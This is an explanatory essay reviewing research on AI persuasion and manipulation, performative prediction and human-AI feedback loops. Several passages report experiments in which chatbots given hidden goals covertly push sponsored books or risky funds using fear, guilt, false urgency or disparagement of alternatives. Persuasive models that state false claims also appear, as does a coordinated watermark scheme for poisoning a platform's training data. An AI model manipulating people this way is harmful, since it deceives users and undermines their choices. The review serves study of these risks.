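*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, separates two kinds of harm. Process harm is the undermining of someone's ability to reason and decide, and by the paper's definition manipulation always involves it. Manipulation causes outcome harm only if it works and leaves the person worse off. If Nora had joined the book club because of a hidden and carefully timed offer, and made friends there, she would have suffered process harm at most. Outcome harm can also occur without manipulation, as when a friend's honest recommendation turns out badly.

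Few if any philosophers think manipulation is wrong only when it harms its target, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. But some dispute that the process of manipulating someone is always harmful. Shlomo Cohen argues that manipulation isn't even typically bad, since people constantly use non-rational means to put each other at ease. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and colleagues, argues that a person can be manipulated and remain fully autonomous, so experiments are needed to find out whether manipulative technology reduces autonomy.

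In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) ran an experiment similar to Nora's case, though it didn't involve loneliness. They asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book from a large catalogue, using either a search page or a chatbot based on one of five leading models. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. When the search page ranked these near the top, 22.4 per cent of people chose one, about what chance would produce. When the chatbot listed them first but described them neutrally, 26.8 per cent did. When the researchers told the chatbot to push them, the figure was 61.2 per cent, and only 22.3 per cent of that group reported noticing any bias.

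Disclosure helped little. With a warning beforehand and a "Sponsored" label on each promoted book, 55.5 per cent of people still chose one, and the drop was small enough to be chance. This is a problem for the view that disclosure turns manipulation into fair persuasion. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people saw the label but didn't connect it with the way the chatbot was arguing, which was often by making the alternatives look worse. Conversations in which it added caveats about the other books, or described them without enthusiasm, were the most likely to end with a sponsored choice, but the researchers didn't assign these tactics, so this is only a correlation.

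The outcome looked fairly harmless, though the study's design made that likely. Participants could swap their book for a dollar, and 30 to 39 per cent kept it, with no reliable difference between groups. After the researchers explained the promotion, that share fell by about five percentage points among people the chatbot had tried to persuade and by one point among those who had used the search page. But sponsorship was random, so the sponsored books were on average as good as the others, which wouldn't be true of a shop using a chatbot to clear its worst stock.

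Akbulut and colleagues measured process and outcome separately in nine studies of the model Gemini 3 Pro, with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. The topics were public policy, finance and health. Participants gave an initial view, then either talked to the model or turned over cards with one-sided information. The model always had a hidden goal, such as getting someone to favour a risky fund over a stable one. The researchers also told it to use manipulative tactics with some participants, while with others they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive. Afterwards, participants faced choices they believed were real, such as whether to give up part of a bonus for a trial of a food supplement.

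To measure the process, the researchers had another language model search the replies for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency. They did this only for the public policy conversations, where they had checked its judgement. At least one cue appeared in 30.3 per cent of replies when the model writing them was instructed to manipulate, and in 8.8 per cent when it was given only a goal, with no instruction to manipulate.

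Using more manipulative cues didn't reliably increase the model's effect on people. On public policy, both versions of the model changed beliefs more often than the cards did, but did not differ significantly from each other. In finance, the manipulative version was better at strengthening beliefs that people already leaned towards, but no better at reversing beliefs or getting people to invest. In health, it reversed more beliefs than the other version did. The other version was worse than the cards at strengthening beliefs. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in the intended direction, while maligning other people and casting doubt on someone's surroundings were associated with more. These correlations are weak evidence, because the researchers did not correct for the number they tested, and the model may have appealed to fear when a person was already resisting.

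Part of the effect in these studies could also come from conversation rather than manipulation, because talking to a model is more engaging than turning over cards. Results varied by country, with India differing from Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. But *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), a smaller trial with 233 participants, found a similar result on tactics. In financial decisions, 35.8 per cent of people moved towards harmful options after talking to a neutral assistant, compared with 62.3 per cent after talking to one with a hidden manipulative aim. When the manipulative assistant also had a set of established psychological strategies, the figure was 59.6 per cent. The goal a model is given seems to matter more than whether it uses recognisable tricks, so a filter for tricks would miss much of the influence.

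### The power of many facts

The largest trials are about political argument, and the most effective method in them, using facts and evidence, looks respectable. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models talk to 76,977 British adults about 707 issues. People rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Compared with a control group, models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.34 points, and models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved it by 10.60. Reframing the issue in terms of the person's moral values did worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive. Across strategies, each extra checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

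AI models can out-persuade skilled people in text conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations, in which participants were not told which they were talking to. The AI models moved opinions 8.2 points further than ordinary people did, 5.6 further than the best performers in a persuasion tournament and 4.6 further than elite debaters, four of them world champions. They also beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points. The canvassers' firm used to raise money for Save the Children. When the canvassers asked people to give the charity part of a £1 bonus, the share given rose by 6.6 percentage points over a control group, compared with 21.3 when AI models asked.

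Speed explains much of the gap in the political conversations. A debater took about a minute and a half to write 54 words, while the models produced nearly 300 almost instantly. When the researchers limited the models to human speed and length, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the models merely tied with coached debaters.

Hardly anyone can inspect 37 claims in a quarter of an hour, so this isn't necessarily the good kind of persuasion, in which people are given reasons they can inspect. People's sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were false, and false claims persuaded about as well as true ones. In the 2025 trials, the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. A model that supplies claims because they persuade, whether or not they are true, comes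 close to manipulation in Klenk's sense, even though it never mentions fear or guilt.

Facts are also less useful for getting people to act. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), AI models tried to get British adults to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. The two studies had 14,779 participants, who counted as signing only if they went to a separate website and entered their name and email address. The conversations lasted seven minutes on average. Compared with a control group that chatted with an AI about something neutral, they raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in Study 1 and by 19.7 points in Study 2, which used new strategies.

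The conversations that most improved people's opinion of a petition were not the ones that got the most signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and conversation type in Study 1, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05. Fifteen is a small sample, but the correlation across the eight strategies in Study 2 was also low, at 0.18. The fact-heavy strategy improved attitudes the most and raised signatures the least, by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a prompt that combined all the strategies. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that attitudes changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already had. Trials that measure only opinions will therefore miss some of what AI can get people to do.

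### How much does knowing the person add?

In the 2025 trials by Hackenburg and colleagues, personalisation made models only slightly more persuasive. The researchers gave models a participant's starting opinion and the reasons behind it, and in some versions also trained them with nine further personal details such as age, gender and party. Personalisation added 0.43 points on average, and no method added more than one point. Instructing a model to use facts added 2.29 points over simply instructing it to persuade.

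Other experiments had different results. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) cites a debate experiment with 900 participants in which GPT-4 with personal information had a success rate of 64.4 per cent, and its odds of persuasion were 81.2 per cent higher than those of human debaters without such information. Because that comparison changes both the debater and the data, the 81.2 per cent figure doesn't measure the effect of the data alone. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026), personalised appeals raised more in donations than generic ones in one study but not in the other, and appeals tailored to the wrong person consistently did worse than both. Seeming attuned to someone isn't enough either. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes experiments in which a chatbot's emotional language and apparent personality changed people's trust and empathy without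 consistently changing what they gave.

One likely reason for the small gains is that a conversation already reveals a lot. A model with no file on someone can still respond to what she writes. Similarly, the models in the Psych-201 study gained almost nothing from people's background when they could see those people's earlier choices. The trials tested personalised arguments, but a model of a person has other uses. Nora's assistant used its model to choose the moment. A campaign could use one to find people who already agree and need only a push to sign, the group in which the petition conversations worked best. None of these trials targeted people when they were lonely or desperate, and doing so would be hard to justify ethically. The results are good evidence that a few demographic facts don't make a message irresistible, but they provide little evidence about the effect of timing.

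A model of how people in general react was more useful. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each possible reply would change a person's mind. At every turn, a chatbot then drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This increased the persuasive effect of open models by 2.32 points, but that of commercial models by an average of only 0.63. A small Llama model rose from about 6 points to 9, level with a far larger commercial model. Using a behaviour model to choose messages by their predicted effect on people is the step from modelling people to steering them, and here it required no personal profile.

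### Digital twins and shadow twins

Future systems will draw on more information than a person's age and party. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) notes that assistants such as Claude and ChatGPT can store memories about their users. Bonagiri and colleagues use the term "cognitive digital twin" for a model of how a specific person thinks, feels or decides, which builders update with data about that person so that it can predict, simulate or stand in for them. A film recommender usually doesn't qualify, because it models little about someone's mind beyond their taste in films.

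In one of their imagined cases, a clinic builds a digital twin of Diego, who has depression, from therapy transcripts, sleep data and phone use. Before speaking to Diego, his therapist can test on the twin whether a blunt message would motivate him or make him ashamed. An insurer could use the same twin to estimate whether he will keep up his treatment, and adjust his coverage.

A related idea is the mimetic model, which imitates how a particular person behaves in some setting, such as how he plays chess or answers emails. It doesn't need to represent his moods or motives. Both kinds of model could appeal to manipulators because they allow rehearsal. A fraudster could try fifty stories on an imitation of someone, at no risk, and then tell the real person only the one that worked.

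Bonagiri and colleagues use "shadow twin" for a twin built without the knowledge or meaningful consent of the person it models. The builder could use purchase histories, workplace monitoring or platform logs, and fill the gaps with information about similar people. Safeguards inside a chatbot do nothing about a shadow twin that another company builds from data it already holds.

A model of someone's weaknesses can do more harm when it is more accurate. Suppose that 100 of a shop's 1,000 customers are lonely on a given evening, and the shop wants to target them with an offer. A useless model that picks 100 customers at random will find about ten of them, and the other 90 it picks will get an oddly timed offer that they may ignore or complain about. A perfect model finds all 100 and bothers nobody else, so the shop exploits ten times as many lonely people and avoids the complaints that might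 have exposed the practice. The donation experiments fit this reasoning, since appeals based on a false picture of the recipient backfired. Errors, which people usually worry about more, also cause harm. A system might correctly predict that a patient will miss appointments but attribute this to low motivation when she actually has no car.

This is why Bonagiri and colleagues want oversight to depend partly on what a model lets its owner do to someone, however accurate the model is. They concede that the term "cognitive digital twin" is slightly speculative, and their cases are hypothetical. Existing models of individuals are also far from perfect. Chiron, for example, predicted only about half of people's held-back answers correctly. But to exploit Nora, her assistant only has to detect one mood somewhat better than chance.

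### Where attention is scarce

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argues that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. The participants in these trials were paid to talk to a chatbot, and the political conversations with AI and expert persuaders lasted a median of 14 minutes. Few voters would talk to a campaign's chatbot for that long without being paid. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that, once the cost of reaching people is included, AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods, a useful saving for a campaign but not a revolutionary one.

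The effects also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect or any effect on donations. In the trials, participants heard from a single persuader, whereas in an election both sides could use AI and partly cancel out each other's effects. The researchers also note that for mass persuasion, how many people see a message can matter more than how persuasive it is.

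These are strong reasons to doubt that chatbots will swing elections by out-arguing everyone, but they apply less well to Nora. She opened the shopping assistant herself, so it already has her attention. A purchase takes a minute, so it matters little to the seller if the effect wears off later. She also hears about competing products from the same assistant, and the chatbot in the book experiment often undersold them. The participants in that experiment weren't spending their own money. Each also used the chatbot only once, so the experiment doesn't show whether regular customers would come to trust such an assistant more or learn to discount its advice.

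## How can the influence of predictions on people be put into mathematics?

A forecast can change what people do even when nobody is trying to persuade them. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern concluded that economic forecasting was impossible, because any forecast published with enough authority would change economic activity and so make itself wrong, according to *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, a survey by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023). If a respected institute predicts a slump, for example, firms may cancel orders and make the slump worse than predicted. The institute could allow for this by predicting a deeper slump, but then firms might cancel even more orders.

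### Forecasts that survive publication

In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a forecaster can in principle find a number that is still correct after people have reacted to it. Grunberg and Modigliani wrote about prices, and Simon about election forecasts that draw voters towards the leader or the underdog.

Suppose an events app forecasts that a share *q* of its users will go to Saturday's street festival, and a share *p* actually goes. If people like to go where others are going, *p* rises with *q*, say as *p* = 0.2 + 0.6*q*. A fifth of users would then go even if the app predicted that nobody would, and every extra ten percentage points in the forecast would raise attendance by six points. A forecast of 10 per cent would be too low, since 26 per cent would go, and a forecast of 90 per cent would be too high, since only 74 per cent would.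 But a forecast of 50 per cent would be correct, since 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5.

A correct forecast exists whenever the outcome is a continuous function of the forecast, which means that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. When the app predicts that a share *q* will go, the share that goes is *R*(*q*). The difference *R*(*q*) − *q* is zero or positive when *q* is 0, because attendance can't be below 0, and zero or negative when *q* is 1, because attendance can't be above 1. A continuous function can't get from positive to negative without passing through zero, so the difference is zero for some forecast, and that forecast comes true. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem gives the same result for forecasts of several numbers at once.

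The proof fails without continuity. Suppose every user hates crowds and stays at home if the app predicts that more than half will go, but goes otherwise. Any published forecast above one half is then wrong because nobody goes, and any forecast of one half or less is wrong because everyone goes.

The theorem also allows for more than one forecast that would come true if made public. Merton's bank, for example, survives if everyone expects it to be sound and fails if everyone expects it to fail. Morgenstern was therefore wrong that a public forecast must defeat itself. But a forecaster who knows that a correct forecast exists still has to find it, and may have to choose between several.

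### Retraining until nothing changes

Machine learning researchers mostly ignored this work. Their standard theory assumes that data come from a fixed source that the model doesn't affect. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues dropped that assumption. In one of their examples, a bank's model rates an applicant as likely to default, so the bank charges her a high interest rate, which makes it harder for her to repay.

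Their main new tool is the distribution map, written *D*(*θ*). Here *θ* stands for the model's parameters, and *D*(*θ*) for the pattern of data that people produce once the model is in use. In the festival example the model has just one parameter, the forecast *q*, and *D*(*q*) is a population in which a share 0.2 + 0.6*q* goes out. A loss function gives each wrong prediction a penalty, and Risk(*θ*, *D*) is the average penalty of model *θ* on data *D*. Two kinds of model then stand out:

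- A performatively stable model is the best fit to the data its own deployment produces. Retraining it on those data would give the same model again.
- A performatively optimal model has the lowest error after deployment, which means the lowest value of Risk(*θ*, *D*(*θ*)). Perdomo and colleagues call this quantity the performative risk.

Companies usually deal with changing data by retraining. Suppose the app's first forecast is 0.1, and its builders judge it by squared error, the average of (*y* − *q*)², where *y* is 1 for a user who goes and 0 for one who doesn't. Squared error on a given set of data is lowest when the forecast equals the observed share. So after 26 per cent of users turn up, the builders retrain and the app predicts 0.26. The next festival draws 35.6 per cent of users, and the one after that 41.4 per cent. Each round closes 40 per cent of the remaining gap to 0.5, so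 the forecasts converge to that value.

Whether retraining converges depends mainly on how strongly people react. Perdomo and colleagues call a distribution map *ε*-sensitive if moving the parameters by some distance changes the data by at most *ε* times that distance. They measure the change in the data with the earth mover's distance, the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, as if both were heaps of soil. At the festival, raising the forecast by 0.1 moves 6 per cent of users from staying to going, so *ε* is 0.6.

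The theorem uses two more numbers to describe the loss function. *γ* measures how sharply the loss curves upwards around its lowest point, and *β* measures how much its slope can change when the data change. Retraining converges to a single stable model if *ε* is less than *γ*/*β*. The proof starts with two models a distance *d* apart. Their data differ by at most *εd*, and the best fits to those two sets of data differ by at most *εdβ*/*γ*. If *εβ*/*γ* is below 1, each round of retraining brings the two models closer together, so retraining leads to the same model from any starting point. For squared error at the festival, *γ* and *β* are both 2 and *εβ*/*γ* is 0.6, which is why 60 per cent of the gap remains after each round.

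When people react too sharply to predictions, retraining can go on forever. If an app predicts a full street, the users who hate crowds all stay at home. The app then retrains to predict an empty street, so they all come out, and the next retraining predicts a full street again.

Later work has loosened these conditions. The original theorem doesn't cover most neural networks, whose loss doesn't curve upwards around a single lowest point. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) avoids this limitation by measuring how people respond to a model's predictions, whatever parameters produced them. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) showed that retraining converges faster, and for a broader class of problems, if builders also use data from earlier deployments. But Kabra and Patel found that with limited samples,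 retraining can fail to converge even when people react in simple and realistic ways, or can converge to a model far from the best one (cited in Sanguino Bautiste, Kehrenberg and colleagues, 2026, *Strategically Deceptive Model Deployment in Performative Prediction*).

### Learning and steering

In the festival example, retraining leads to the worst forecast by the builders' own measure, expected squared error. If a share *p* of users goes, the expected squared error of a forecast *q* is *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*². Substituting 0.2 + 0.6*q* for *p* gives 0.2 + 0.2*q* − 0.2*q*². This error is highest, at 0.25, at the stable forecast of 0.5, and falls to 0.20 at *q* = 0 and *q* = 1.

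The error is lower at the extremes because people there behave more alike. If the app predicts an empty street, 80 per cent of users stay at home, and if it predicts that everyone will go, 80 per cent go. At 0.5 they split evenly, so a prediction about any one of them is no better than a coin toss. The extreme forecasts are wrong about the crowd as a whole, since a fifth of users do the opposite, but they are closer than a forecast of 0.5 to what the typical user does.

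Hardt and Mendler-Dünner divide the performative risk into two parts to show what is going on. If model *φ* is in use now and the builders are considering model *θ*, then:

Risk(*θ*, *D*(*θ*)) = Risk(*θ*, *D*(*φ*)) + [Risk(*θ*, *D*(*θ*)) − Risk(*θ*, *D*(*φ*))]

The first term is the new model's error on the data that people produce now, and reducing it is learning. The part in brackets is the change in error once people respond to the new model, and reducing that is steering. If the app now predicts 0.1, its options look like this:

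| New forecast | Error on present data | Change as people respond | Error after deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (no change) | 0.218 | 0 | 0.218 |
| 0.26 (retraining) | 0.192 | +0.046 | 0.238 |
| 0 | 0.260 | −0.060 | 0.200 |
| 1 | 0.740 | −0.540 | 0.200 |

Retraining gives the best result on present data but the worst after deployment. The forecast of 1 seems far too high on present data, when only 26 per cent of users are going, but it changes their behaviour so much that it ties for the best result after deployment.

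Retraining can settle on the best model if people react less strongly. With *p* = 0.3 + 0.4*q*, it still settles at 0.5 with an error of 0.25, but that is now the lowest error, and the extreme forecasts have an error of 0.30. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) gives the general threshold. If the distribution map meets a further technical condition, the performative risk is guaranteed to be convex, or bowl-shaped, when *ε* is at most *γ*/2*β*, half the limit for retraining to converge. For the festival, the limits are 0.5 for convexity and 1 for convergence. A sensitivity of 0.6 lies between them, so retraining converges reliably but can converge to the worst model.

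Perdomo and colleagues had proved that stable and optimal models lie near each other when the loss is well behaved, but the guaranteed distance can be too large to be useful. In the festival example, their result guarantees only that the two forecasts are within 0.6 of each other. Every possible forecast is already within 0.5 of the stable one, so the guarantee rules out nothing. The builders can't see the problem in their data either, because at the stable point the app predicts that half will go and half do, whether people react strongly or weakly.

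Steering can also push groups apart. Perdomo and colleagues give an example with two types of people, which Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues retell as a story about loans. In the example, 60 per cent of one group and 40 per cent of an equally large group would repay if the model predicted a 50 per cent chance for everyone. Each percentage point that a prediction moves above or below 50 raises or lowers actual repayment by 0.3 points. Retraining settles on predictions of about 64 and 36 per cent, which match actual repayment. The predictions with the lowest error are 75 and 25 per cent, and actual repayment is then 67.5 and 32.5 per cent. These predictions reduce the bank's error only from 0.230 to 0.225, but they exaggerate the difference between the groups and make the real difference larger.

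A builder can end up steering people without meaning to. Suppose the app predicts 0.5 and its builders run an A/B test, showing a forecast of 0.4 to some users and 0.6 to others. Both versions have an error of 0.248, slightly better than the 0.25 of the original forecast. If the builders keep either one and repeat the test around it, each time keeping the version with the lowest error after deployment, the forecast will gradually move to 0 or 1, even if they have no theory of how people react.

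Still, the best model is much harder to find than a stable one. As Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) explain in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, builders can confirm that a model is stable by retraining it once on the data it produces, but to confirm that it is optimal, they would have to know how every other possible model would do on the data that model would produce.

Past records often can't show how a prediction affected the outcome. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) studies when they can. The records must at least include the predictions, which many builders don't save. Even then, if a bank's model always gives the same score to the same kind of applicant, nobody can tell in general whether such applicants default because of their finances or because of the score. Random variation in the scores would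 separate the two effects. Coarse categories can also help, because two almost identical applicants may fall on different sides of a cut-off and get different interest rates.

### Performative power

A forecaster whom nobody listens to can't steer. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, turned this into a measure of how far a firm can change the behaviour of a population through its choice of predictions or rankings. In their definition, *U* is the set of people concerned and *F* the set of changes the firm could make. For each person *u*, *z*(*u*) is the person's present behaviour and *z_f*(*u*) what it would be if the firm made change *f*. Performative power is then

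*P* = sup over *f* in *F* of (1/|*U*|) Σ E[dist(*z*(*u*), *z_f*(*u*))]

where the sum runs over everyone in *U*, E is the expected value, and "dist" is whatever measure of difference the investigator chooses. In words, take the average change in behaviour that each possible action would cause, and find the largest. ("Sup" is the mathematician's term for the largest value, or the limit that the values approach.)

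Suppose the festival app now predicts 0.5, and a higher forecast never deters anyone from going. If the app could raise attendance from 50 to 80 per cent by switching to a forecast of 1, then 30 per cent of users would change what they do, and *P* is 0.3. If it could change its forecast by at most 0.1, *P* would be 0.06. *P* therefore means little unless the investigator also states which actions and which behaviour it covers.

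Hardt and colleagues proved that performative power, *P*, limits what a firm can gain by steering. A model trained in the ordinary way has an error at most 4*LP* higher than that of the best possible model, where *L* is the most that the loss can change per unit of change in the data. If *P* is zero, a firm can only learn, much as a small farmer has to accept the market price of wheat. For a firm with a lot of power, the limit can be too loose to be useful. At the festival, the limit is 1.2, but the real gain from steering is 0.05.

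Hardt and colleagues studied a simple market model in which people adjust their behaviour to get a favourable decision. They found that a monopoly has the most power, especially if it can personalise its decisions. People will put up with more from a firm when they have no good alternative. If two firms offer perfect substitutes, each firm's power can fall to zero, just as competition can wipe out the profits of two shops selling identical goods.

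Competition also removes the reward for steering at the festival, as long as each app has to predict the behaviour of all users. Suppose two apps have half the users each and both predict 0.5. An app that switches to an extreme forecast influences only its own half, and its error rises from 0.25 to 0.35, so neither app gains by moving away from 0.5. But if each app only has to predict its own users, it gains by steering them, just as a single app would. Many platforms are probably closer to this second case, since they mostly predict what people do on the platform itself.

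### Swapping search results

Measuring performative power requires an experiment, or a natural event that resembles one. Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, ran an experiment on search engines without the companies' help. Their browser extension rearranged the results page in about 40 milliseconds, before the user saw it. For each search, it chose at random how to change the page, for example by swapping the first two results or hiding the advertisements. Over five months, they recorded 56,971 clicks from 85 people doing their ordinary searches, nearly all on Google.

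The top result normally got 43 per cent of clicks. It got 24 per cent when the extension moved it down one place, and lost more than half of its clicks when moved down two. Advertisements and shopping boxes took further clicks away. On pages where Google showed a shopping box, a result moved to second place below such extras got 66 per cent fewer clicks than when it came first and the extras were hidden. Those pages made up only 3.2 per cent of the data.

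In every arrangement, the result shown first got the most clicks on average. A search engine that learned only from raw clicks would therefore find evidence for almost any order it chose, so nearly every ranking is close to performatively stable. But position alone didn't determine which results users clicked. Google's own top result got more clicks in first place than the other results did when the extension put them there, which suggests that Google's order reflected relevance.

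The experiment was modelled on a real dispute, in which the European Commission fined Google's parent company 2.42 billion euros in 2017 for favouring its own shopping comparison service and demoting rivals. The EU's highest court upheld the ruling in 2024. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues work through what their results could mean for such a rival. They assume that 80 per cent of its visitors come from Google, and that 70 per cent of those arrive when it is one of the top two results. If Google can take away 66 per cent of the clicks on the first result, and a fifth less than that on the second, it can redirect about 30 per cent of the rival's traffic. Only the 66 per cent comes from the experiment. The other figures are assumptions, though the Commission had found that Google supplied up to 82 per cent of such sites' traffic.

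The researchers had contacted the participants personally, so the exact percentages may not hold for everyone. The Commission's case file reports an effect of similar size in Britain for a drop of two places, which makes the main result more credible. The experiment is strong evidence that a search engine can redirect traffic, but a click is a minor choice, and the experiment didn't test whether the rearranged pages changed what anyone believed or wanted.

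### Showing one model and using another

So far the app has published the same forecast that it uses. Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues consider a firm that publishes one forecast and uses another. A bank might publish a simple credit model, which applicants adapt to, but decide on loans with a secret one. An airline might advertise one price on a comparison site and charge another on its own booking page.

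Deception lowers the firm's error even further. In the festival example, 20 per cent of users go if the app publishes a forecast of 0. The app can then privately predict 0.2, for an error of 0.16, compared with 0.20 for the best honest forecast. Having two models can't make the firm do worse, because it could always make them the same. Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues prove that, under standard conditions on the loss, the firm does strictly better whenever the best honest model isn't stable. Their simulations, one of airline-style pricing and one using real credit records with simulated reactions, agreed with the theory.

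A firm might limit its deception because customers could notice and leave. Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues include this as a "deception cost", which grows with the distance between the public and the private model, and argue that it doesn't protect people enough. In the festival example, an app that keeps its two forecasts within 0.1 of each other can still publish 0 and use 0.1. Its error is then 0.17, and it gets three quarters of the gain from unlimited deception. People also can't easily leave a lender or an employer, which is why the researchers want regulation. Their model assumes, however, that people keep believing what the firm publishes.

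### Users who steer the model

Users can steer a firm's model too, by changing the data it learns from. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a strategy in which a group agrees to add a rare signal to its data, such as a hidden watermark in its videos, and to pair that signal with the label it wants the model to learn. A model trained on this data should then give that label to anything that carries the signal.

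A small group can succeed. If a share *α* of users takes part and the signal occurs in a share *ξ* of everyone else's data, the strategy works with a probability of at least 1 − *ξ*(1 − *α*)/*α*. Suppose 1 per cent of video makers join in and the watermark appears by chance in one ordinary video out of 10,000. The probability of success is then at least 99 per cent. If the platform promotes videos that get the label, and promotion is worth £100 to a video's maker, members gain at least £99 each on average. The more the platform's predictions affect people's incomes, the more such a group can gain.

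This result assumes that the firm learns the best possible predictor from its data and doesn't look for coordinated signals. A real platform might notice the watermark and discard the videos. The group also has to organise itself, and Hardt and Mendler-Dünner leave its members' incentives largely to future work. Researchers have begun to study more practical versions, including ones where listeners reorder playlists to promote little-known musicians and drivers try to raise prices on ride-hailing platforms.

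### What the equations leave out

In the theory's basic form, the distribution map depends only on the model deployed, not on what people have experienced before. An app that wrongly predicted an empty festival every week would never lose its influence, though real users would soon ignore it. Some extensions let people's responses depend on the past, and one lets them lose trust in a model that makes inaccurate predictions. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner also acknowledge that the theory doesn't capture Hacking's looping effects, in which the categories themselves change, as they would if "going" to the festival came to mean something different.

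The theory also takes the loss function as given. That is reasonable for the festival, where a user either goes or doesn't. The loss is harder to define for a chatbot's advice about a divorce, because people disagree about which answer is correct and may change their minds after reading it. Hardt and colleagues note that the distinction between learning and steering also applies to goals such as profit, but somebody still has to specify the goal before anyone can calculate how much a firm gains by steering.

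The performative risk also doesn't measure whether people are better off. The festival app is equally accurate when it keeps 80 per cent of its users at home and when it brings 80 per cent of them out, and the equations would be the same if the event were a blood drive or a night at a casino. A self-fulfilling prediction can be both accurate and harmful. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) discusses the example of doctors who withdraw treatment from a patient because a model predicts that she will die. Researchers can add welfare to the model as a separate quantity. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a study of lending that did so by counting the damage a default does to the borrower as well as the bank's loss. It found that common fairness rules, imposed on the lender to help a disadvantaged group, may leave that group no better off in the long run than no rule at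 all.

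## How do deployed AI systems change what people think and do?

AI systems can also change people simply by answering their questions or helping with their work. The evidence is strongest for effects on judgement. In controlled experiments, people's judgements shifted towards an AI system's within an hour or two. It is much less certain how long these shifts last, and claims about language, attachment and lost skills often rest on observation or argument rather than experiments.

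### A small bias that grows

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) built most of a feedback loop in the laboratory. First, 50 people each saw 100 sets of 12 faces, with each set shown for half a second, and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53 per cent of the time.

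The researchers then trained an image-recognition model on these 5,000 answers. On new sets of faces, half of which were in fact more sad, the model answered "more sad" 65 per cent of the time. When they trained it on the correct answers instead, it was 96 per cent accurate and showed almost no bias.

The model turned a bias of 3 percentage points into one of 15 because people's answers were noisy. People were right only 63 per cent of the time, so the faces were a poor guide to what a person would answer, and a model can then reduce its errors by favouring the more common answer. If people answered at random but said "sad" 53 per cent of the time, the faces would be no help, and the best strategy would be to answer "sad" every time, which would be right 53 per cent of the time. Glickman and Sharot trained a model on random answers of this kind, and it answered "sad" every time. When they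 instead trained a model on correct answers with 3 per cent switched to "sad", its bias stayed at 3 points.

In the last step, 50 new people did the task alone and, once they had practised, showed almost no bias. On each of 300 further trials, they gave an answer, saw the model's answer and could then change their own. When the model disagreed with them, they changed their answer about a third of the time. They may have been deferring to the model, so the more important measure was their first answer, which they gave before seeing the model's. The share of first answers that were "more sad" rose from 51 per cent in the first block of trials to 61 per cent in the last, as people learned the model's bias and applied it themselves.

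Glickman and Sharot also tested whether people were responding to the answers or to the label "AI". Some groups saw answers from other people in place of the model's, and in two groups the researchers misled participants about the source. The table gives the rise in "more sad" answers compared with the same people's answers beforehand:

| Whose answers people saw | Told it was an AI | Told it was a person |
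|---|---|---|
| The model's | 6.4 points | 3.9 points |
| Other people's | 2.5 points | 0.9 points (could be chance) |

Both the answers and the label made a difference. The label mattered most for whether people changed their answer on the spot. They did so in about 32 per cent of disagreements with a supposed AI, whether or not it really was one, but in only 11 to 17 per cent of disagreements with a supposed person. The researchers recruited new people for each combination of answers and label, which is a slightly weaker design than randomly dividing one pool of people.

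Accurate AI can improve people's judgement in the same way. In another experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of a cloud of moving dots was drifting to the right. Working alone, they were wrong by 15.0 points on average. They then worked with three algorithms, in varying order, each time giving their own estimate before seeing the algorithm's. With an algorithm that was always correct, their average error fell to 13.5 points. With one that overstated the rightward share by about 25 points, their own estimates of that share rose by about 2 points.

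Both effects were larger when people spent the whole session with one algorithm. In follow-up studies with 50 people each, the accurate algorithm cut errors by 3.6 points and the biased one left people with a bias of 5.0 points, and both effects grew as the session went on. People in the main experiment were bad at noticing the biased algorithm's influence. They thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, although the two had influenced them equally.

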